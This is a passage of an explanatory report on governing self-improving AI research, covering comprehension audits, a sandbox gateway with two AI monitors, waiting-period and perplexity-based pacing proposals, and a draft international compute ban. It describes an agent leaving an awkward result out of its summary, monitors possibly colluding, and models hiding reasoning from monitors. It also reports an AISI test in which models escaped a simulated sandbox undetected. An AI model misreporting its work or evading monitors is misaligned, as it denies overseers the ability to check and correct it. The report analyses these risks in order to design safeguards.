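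The other threshold is much higher. Agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues proposed no measurement for this threshold and thought AI might never cross it.

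They described both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", unlike the if-then commitments in company policies. They argued that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for the threshold before preparing them would be too late.

The safeguard on computing power is the easiest for an outsider to check, because machines keep records of what they run. An auditor could compare the work a company authorised with the work its data centres did. The paper also proposed limits on the computing power available to each experiment, and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. For the duty to inform governments, it suggested continuous testing of internal models and interviews with technical staff. Governments might need new legal powers to act on this information, it added.

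It is much harder to verify that a company's employees understand how it trained a model than to verify that it kept records, because the records can be complete even if none of the employees could explain them.

### Examining the people who approve the research

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits", which test whether anyone at a company understands the research its AI systems produce. An auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Other AI audits examine models, documents or procedures rather than what staff know.

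The auditors can choose any "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much AI did.

The auditors first spend long enough inside the company to learn its systems. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs that people paid them little attention. Then they read the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where team members may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the contribution, so studying it the night before shouldn't help.

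At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs to understand deeply the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it, and to be quite familiar with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because current science doesn't make that possible.

The engineer who approved a training change after reading the agent's one-page summary would probably fail such an audit. The auditors would have read the experimental record, so they might also find the awkward result the agent left out. But a team that knew the recipe's design and results well could pass even if it had no idea why the new recipe made the model flatter its users. The audit can establish that people are keeping up with the research, but not that the research is safe. Bodkin and colleagues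 accept this and describe the audits as an early warning and a brake.

The brake applies after a failed audit. The team stops developing the contribution, and the company holds back every system that depends on it, including systems for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know. The restrictions stay in force while a review board hears any appeal.

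Auditors can't examine everything, so much depends on the sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, then *n* randomly chosen audits will find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99%. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to find a single dangerous change that nobody understood. To find that change, the auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

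No frontier company has tried these audits, so no results exist. Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also studied code changes from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

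Those figures don't show that reviewers stopped trying. A rise of 183% means 2.83 times as much code, so if reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. Where the study detected no AI use, the share of changes reviewed by a person stayed at about 80%. Among accounts that submit changes in bulk, it fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by the end of the study period, although part of that decline reflects a different mix of projects. The study supports the worry, but it doesn't measure the problem at large AI companies, where it matters most and where staff work under different pressures from open-source volunteers.

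Bodkin and colleagues estimate that in a three-month pilot, two auditors could carry out 22 audits, using about 1,000 hours of their own time and 150 hours of staff time. One test would be whether two auditors who grade the same meeting separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits were too weak to find them. The shortage of suitable auditors is a more serious obstacle than the time required, since auditors need the expertise of the people they question and shouldn't depend on the company for money or access.

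### Controls outside the system's reach

Overseers need to be able to block a change as well as understand it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from a formal result that a program able to rewrite itself can also rewrite any safeguard inside it, so the check must be outside everything the program can write to. The paper recommends regular external audits and a human veto over self-modification, with the equipment that enforces the veto kept physically and administratively separate.

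The paper also says that human and institutional oversight is at present the only such boundary. That seems too strong, because simple software that the model has no permission to alter can also enforce a limit, as long as people control the permissions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists several measures of this kind, including tests the system has never seen, verification in an isolated environment, and outside control over which changes become permanent. These make it harder for a system to certify its own improvements, but they work less well if the separate verifier has the same blind spots as the system it checks.

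Ginns and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a structure they designed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in December 2026. They argue safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work and keep up with it, and that someone is accountable for it. Self-improving AI could undermine all these assumptions at once.

In this design, the research model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and can affect anything outside it only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary digital infrastructure with no AI model in it. It permits only operations people have approved in advance, records every action and can stop any action immediately. It also compares what the model does with what the model had permission to do, so the model can't propose one action and carry out another.

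Before a project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model learns or how it will be tested, needs a written case and human approval.

Two AI monitors watch the work. One comes from the same provider as the research model and checks every action before the gateway carries it out. Ginns and colleagues think only a model of similar ability could check everything, but they warn that such a closely related model might share the research model's weaknesses or collude with it. The second monitor, from a different provider, must therefore approve everything outside the routine tier and check samples of the rest. This second monitor reports to an independent review panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board.

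### One training change under these rules

The earlier example of an agent trying to change a training recipe shows how the parts work together. Before the agent starts, researchers would probably put its 200 small experiments in the routine tier, which lets it run them without waiting for anyone. The first monitor checks each action, the second checks a sample, and the gateway logs everything in a record that shows any later tampering. A party outside the company receives a copy.

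The agent then proposes giving more weight to one kind of practice problem. This would change the process that produces the next model, so someone must submit a written case to human reviewers. The case should explain what the change is for, what the experiments found and how the company could reverse the change. If the agent writes the case, the reviewers are in the same position as the engineer with the one-page summary, except that they can compare the case with the gateway's record of all 200 experiments. A careful reviewer could then find anything the agent left out.

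Both monitors must also approve the change. If either objects, it can freeze the run immediately, and only a human member of the external panel can restart it, not the company's managers or the monitors. If nobody objects and the reviewers approve, the gateway allows only this change.

Creating a successor, or promoting it to do the research itself, always needs a human decision separate from that approval. Even after a thousand harmless-looking changes, a person would still have to decide whether the resulting model could take over any work. Ginns and colleagues intend this as a brake on the whole loop. Its strength depends on how long the reviewers take and what they test, since a signature alone would delay the next generation by only a few seconds.

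The main drawback for the company is interrupted work. If its agents took 100,000 actions a day and the monitors wrongly stopped one in every 10,000, the external panel would have to examine ten frozen runs a day. Unless the panel had technical staff on duty at all hours, the company would have a strong reason to ask for less sensitive monitors.

The second monitor also raises a commercial problem. Either the developer has to show its most secret research to a rival's model, or the rival has to let its model run on the developer's machines. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for fear of helping competitors, so neither arrangement would be easy to agree on. Ginns and colleagues say the company would have to be willing or legally required to do it. An openly available model could serve as the monitor without exposing any secrets, though it would usually be weaker than the model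 it had to watch.

Ginns and colleagues tried their structure on five imagined incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have already shown in experiments. The structure stopped three before they took effect, but the other two got past the approvals and monitors. The exercise was done on paper and the designers chose the incidents themselves, so the result doesn't estimate how many real incidents the structure would stop. It does suggest that they don't expect prior checks to catch everything, which makes the outside record and the power to freeze later work essential parts of the design.

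### What AI monitors can judge

Much of this structure depends on AI systems monitoring other AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

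One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which lets a monitor read it. AISI tested this by having models solve mathematics problems without written working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

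Another experiment is closer to the Centre's design. AISI instructed models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about

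0.36 × 0.45 = 16%

of all runs. AISI tested a version from before release with its safeguards switched off, and the newest model in the study, whose developer it did not name, did less well, at 32%.

The result weakens the case for a design that relies on monitors alone. It does less to weaken the case for one with a strict gateway, because the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. A stronger barrier leaves fewer simple ways out, so there is more for the monitor to detect. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

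Spotting a forbidden action is also a narrower task than judging whether proposed research is sound, and AISI's sandbox experiment didn't test that judgement. Bodkin and colleagues argue that until someone proves AI review adequate, it can't replace people's understanding of the systems they build. They still consider it an important control and cite research in which models write critiques to help human reviewers.

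The Centre's design follows the same principle, since people approve the written cases. A monitor might flag a case that omits an experiment in the record, but a person would decide whether the argument for a new safety test is good. People can also miss a weak argument in a well-written case, so several reviewers who reach their views separately would be safer than one.

### Undoing a change

Some bad changes will get through, so the company also needs a way to reverse them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that removing an unsafe component may not be enough, because the skills, workflows or successor models that came from it may still be affected.

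In the earlier example of a grader that prefers confident answers to correct ones, deleting the grader doesn't fix the successor it has already influenced, or a third model that the successor has since graded. The company has to trace every model that learned from those grades, go back to a saved copy from before the fault, and train again from there. It can do this only if it kept the copies and recorded which system produced which data. The Centre's record would help with the tracing. Retraining several generations would still be expensive, and after a few months of fast progress a company might be very reluctant to discard the work.

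The same paper therefore proposes that the decision to accept a change should depend on how far the change reaches, the evidence that it is safe, who authorised it and whether anyone can reverse it, and not on better performance alone. It also notes that in physical systems, restoring the software is a separate task from containing what the software has already done. This is true of purely digital incidents too. Restoring an earlier model at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face after the break-in.

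*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends independent approval of updates and new tests of each successor. It also recommends retesting after a system has revised its own method of improvement and used the new method. A fault in the method can affect every model it produces. The paper finds little evidence so far on systems that revise and then reuse their own improvement method, so nobody knows how well safeguards keep working over many rounds of revision.

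### Where routine development ends

A company couldn't apply all these controls to every use of AI in its research, and it would gain little by trying, so someone has to decide which uses need them. An agent that repairs a broken computing cluster, for example, doesn't need a written case and a foreign monitor.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is trying to establish when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. When it announced its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, IST (2026) acknowledged that there were still no agreed signals for this. The project started in August 2026 with an initial grant of $875,000, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar conference. IST aims to produce thresholds that people can act on, procedures for raising the alarm, and guidance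 for developers.

Krystal Jackson, who leads *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations are a better unit to assess than models because the same model can be harmless in one configuration and risky in another, a difference that testing the model alone would miss. IST also expects self-improvement to come from many small gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents.

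IST's partner, the Future of Life Institute, expects a more sudden change. The institute's Hamza Chaudhry said at the launch that recursive self-improvement "will compress years of AI development into days", whereas METR estimates a twofold speedup for Anthropic. If the acceleration stays gradual, a company will pass through many intermediate configurations, and where the stricter rules begin will matter a great deal.

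Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) offers one possible test. It reserves the term for systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms behind their own intelligence, get better at making such changes with each round, and do so with little human control. The agent that repairs a cluster doesn't meet the first condition, but agents that make a thousand changes a week to a training recipe under one standing instruction could meet all three.

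The agent whose recipe change needs an engineer's approval is harder to classify. Its change lasts and may help produce a better researcher. Whether people control the loop depends on whether the engineer understands what they are approving, which a comprehension audit would test. A company could also formally leave the category by requiring one more click of approval. It would be safer to use the first two conditions to decide which systems need strong safeguards, and the third to judge whether the company has provided them.

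The Stanford article turns its definition into two questions for company directors. Can the system alter its own code or training procedures from one release to the next without human review of each material change? Does the company log those changes well enough to reconstruct them? An auditor could answer both from access rights and records, even if people haven't agreed on what pace of change is too fast.

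## Proposals to pace automated AI research

People need time to understand a change before they can properly approve it, but the oversight designs do not specify how much time they get. Between July and December 2026, employees of AI companies, a think tank, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to "pace" automated research, or limit its speed so that safety work can keep up. The employees asked only for the means to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed a more specific limit, one based on the calendar and the other partly on how well a model predicts text.

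### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Later signatures took the total past 1,300. The programmer Simon Willison named some of the best-known signatories: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

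In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing automated AI development. They argued that society may need more time for security and oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no one yet has a way to slow everyone down together. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which reprints much of the text, stresses that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The letter sets no threshold, safeguard or deadline, which is probably part of why so many employees of rival companies signed it.

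Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording reflected what the government had already done that year. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. The government could evidently hold back a particular model, but it had no way to slow research across the field.

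### Moving resources instead of stopping work

A week later the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to define "pacing" precisely. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found some empirical support for the signatories' belief that full automation is close, but thought the evidence was weaker on how much automation would speed up progress and how dangerous it would be.

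One pacing proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff away from that activity. It could use them to spread existing AI more widely, by running models for customers and building new applications, or to make further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and disease.

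Suppose a company uses 30% of its computing power for agents that invent new training methods, and this activity passes a threshold. The company might move half of that computing power to serving customers and a quarter to testing its models. The chips could still earn money, so this would cost much less than leaving them idle. But the company could spend the extra revenue on more chips for research. Safety work can also make models more capable, so somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work.

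Fist and colleagues wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. They did not set the thresholds or choose the incentives. They also emphasised that paced research might still be much faster than today's. They were concerned that jumps like the one from Claude Mythos, which greatly raised the cyber capabilities of frontier models, could happen every week or even every day.

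### The September statements

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved closer to calling for a slowdown in September. On September 6, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) linked the remark to a debate inside OpenAI about how fast to go.

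Later that month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can catch up, though he thought progress would still seem fast. He proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

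OpenAI published its own statement, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. OpenAI called for a mechanism to connect national and international standards, and for common measurements and rules on reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead. It did not propose a limit on the speed of self-improvement. A shared limit would first require common measurements, since companies can't comply with the same limit if each measures progress differently.

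### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and resident evaluators would check whether the safeguards worked as described. The fourth principle would limit the speed of self-improvement. The fifth would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

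This power would cover internal models as well as commercial releases, which no US state law does. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials don't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure more easily than the strength of a safety argument.

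The speed limit, the most original of the five principles, would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable frontier model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. The rule depends on how capable the model is, how old it is and what the company does with it, so nobody has to decide exactly where recursive self-improvement begins.

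### Three generations a year

Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months and immediately uses each one to help build the next. If it stopped all capabilities research during a 90-day wait after each model, each generation would take about 212 days (122 of work and 90 of waiting), and the company would produce about 1.7 generations a year instead of three.

In practice, research would continue with the previous model, which Amodei's rule allows. Let *r* be the speed of research with that older model as a share of its speed with the new one. Each generation then takes

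122 + 90 × (1 − *r*) days.

If the older model is half as useful, the 90-day wait sets progress back by only 45 days. This table shows the number of generations per year for different waits.

| Research speed during the wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Half the speed with the new model | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 80% of the speed with the new model | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

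In the meantime, the company could test the new model for dangerous abilities and hidden goals, use it for safety research, and sell it to customers. Other uses are harder to classify. For example, an agent that repairs the computing cluster used to train the next model helps that model arrive sooner, even though the repairs aren't capabilities research in the ordinary sense.

The wait would have a stronger effect if research became much faster. A company that needed only 30 days to build a model could finish several during one 90-day wait, but it could not use any model less than 90 days old to help build them. If each model helped build the next, there could therefore be only about four generations a year, however fast the models worked. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

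The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what triggers it. A company that made ten small improvements, each too modest to count as "significantly greater", might never have to wait. It could also use a nearly finished version for research before declaring the training complete. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published three weeks before Amodei's essay, describes a design that addresses both problems.

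In this design, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Before using one internally for anything except safety testing, the developer must send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights) and then wait. The auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one the developer registered, without seeing the weights. The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so several small improvements can together trigger it. Training can continue during the wait. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

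This proposal is stricter than Amodei's because it blocks nearly all internal use, not just capabilities research. It is also easier to check, since an auditor would only need to establish whether the company had used the model, not for what purpose.

### How much time the wait would gain

Lifland estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, which generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by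 37. These delays are short because the best model already in use is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both estimates come from one model of AI progress, so their rough agreement adds little support for either.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A four-month delay is well short of that. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. An agency could impose a wait that long under Amodei's plan, but companies would object to it far more strongly than to a shorter one.

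Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. The commitment covers only Anthropic's own use, so if the company released a model within the 14 days, a competitor could use it for AI research before Anthropic did.

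Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Lifland views the offer more favourably because the experiment lets Anthropic practise the technique, and because using it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation by about two weeks. In his model, Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

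### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

OpenAI proposed limits based on what models can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The "loss" on each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is

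e^1.39 = 4.

On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures this loss after pre-training, before later training teaches the model to reason at length and act as an agent. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next important capabilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, possibly as soon as 2027. If these figures use natural logarithms,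 as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 and would be about 2.0 in that range.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. However, the new trend is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

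Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a broader case on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human capabilities, and to raise the limits only after developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if the milestones are demanding, but OpenAI has not said who would judge whether a developer had reached one.

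Unlike most capability thresholds, a limit on a model's loss could apply before the model does any research, because the developer learns the loss before the model has become a finished agent. The limit also covers gains from better methods, which a cap on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

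### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. On a similar index that METR studied, a difference of 15.5 points was about a year's progress before the recent acceleration. A limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as equals. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss also barely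 changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

The omission could make a limit harmful as well as incomplete. If companies couldn't improve pre-training any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Models can learn to exploit the scoring at that stage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He found that the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models with equally good pre-training still rose 52% as fast as the frontier for open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would probably put more effort into other methods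 than these developers did, which would weaken the cap further.

A company could also game the measure. It might move useful training data from pre-training to a later stage, so that the model it measured looked weaker than the one it eventually used. It could also choose test code that is unusually hard to predict. Kaplan says the companies' scales can't be compared, because each developer tests on its own private code. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be an unsuitable guide for choosing between models.

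Some of these problems have remedies. An independent evaluator could test every developer's model on the same secret text and measure the loss per character rather than per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan suggests that evaluators inside the companies, independent testers and regulatory scrutiny could discourage gaming. Pachocki did not propose using loss alone, so a test of the finished model could accompany it. The limit would then depend on two measurements with different weaknesses, and cheating on both would be harder.

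### The case against slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford licensed testers, resident evaluators and large legal teams more easily than a new competitor can. They also have the expertise to shape the thresholds, and a ceiling just above their current models would stop anyone from overtaking them by much.

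The waiting period would mainly burden the leading developer, since it applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Amodei also rejects two provisions that a company seeking protection would want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. The charge of seeking protection is more convincing against OpenAI's limits, because developers would choose them and measure their own compliance. Fist and colleagues excluded measures likely to create a regulatory system that someone could misuse.

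Antitrust law may also prohibit competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, even with good motives, because customers benefit when companies race to improve them. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Legislation would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be following a law rather than an agreement with each other. Kaplan describes the OpenAI proposal as one that developers could adopt individually, which may also help. But The Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki wants rival companies to agree on a stopping point, which looks much more like the agreement the plaintiffs allege.

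Other critics doubt that there is a runaway process to slow down. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, said in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that attempts to have AI models train better ones had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the earlier acceleration, which came with reasoning models, was about 90% and dates it to April 2024. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without AI systems doing most of the research. Fist and colleagues add that even full automation might only keep progress at its present pace. If so, slowing down would delay new medicines and economic growth for no benefit.

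OpenAI's loss figures and METR's estimate for Anthropic, both published in November, have strengthened the evidence for acceleration since those arguments appeared. Neither shows that the gains will keep compounding. But if the sceptics are right and a new model is hardly better at research than the old one, *r* is close to 1 and a waiting period causes almost no delay. The wait slows progress substantially only if each model makes research much faster, which is the situation its supporters fear. OpenAI's limits, by contrast, could hold back a useful model even if it had no effect on the pace of research.

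The objection with the most support among AI companies is that slowing down helps less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing belief that a slowdown may be necessary but that no single company can start one without falling behind. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The same reasoning applies between countries, and Amodei opposes a general pause because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

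A law that applied to every American developer would remove the disadvantage at home. Individual companies can also withstand a temporary pause. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and the company released a new flagship model in November. Amodei argues that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A delay of two to five months might fit within that lead.

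Lifland doesn't think a delay of that length would make superintelligence safe. He expects the necessary research to take many years, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that only an agreement with China can make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting China win. He accepts that rivals would benefit from a long pause by one country, and for that reason seeks a common limit that both countries could verify.

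## An international ban and how it could be checked

Lifland's proposal depends on a limit that the United States and China could each verify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted such a limit in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

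Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they think somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join an agreement, under a council that the United States and China would control at first. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

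### What the draft would forbid

The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer reports the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
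| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law applies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the agreement's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

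Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24, so small unregistered clusters would be useful for experiments but impractical for training a prohibited model. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would pass that limit in less than three hours.

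The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The ban covers research done by AI agents as well as people. Unlike the Beijing red line, it has no general exception for research that a person approves.

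### Why efficiency matters so much

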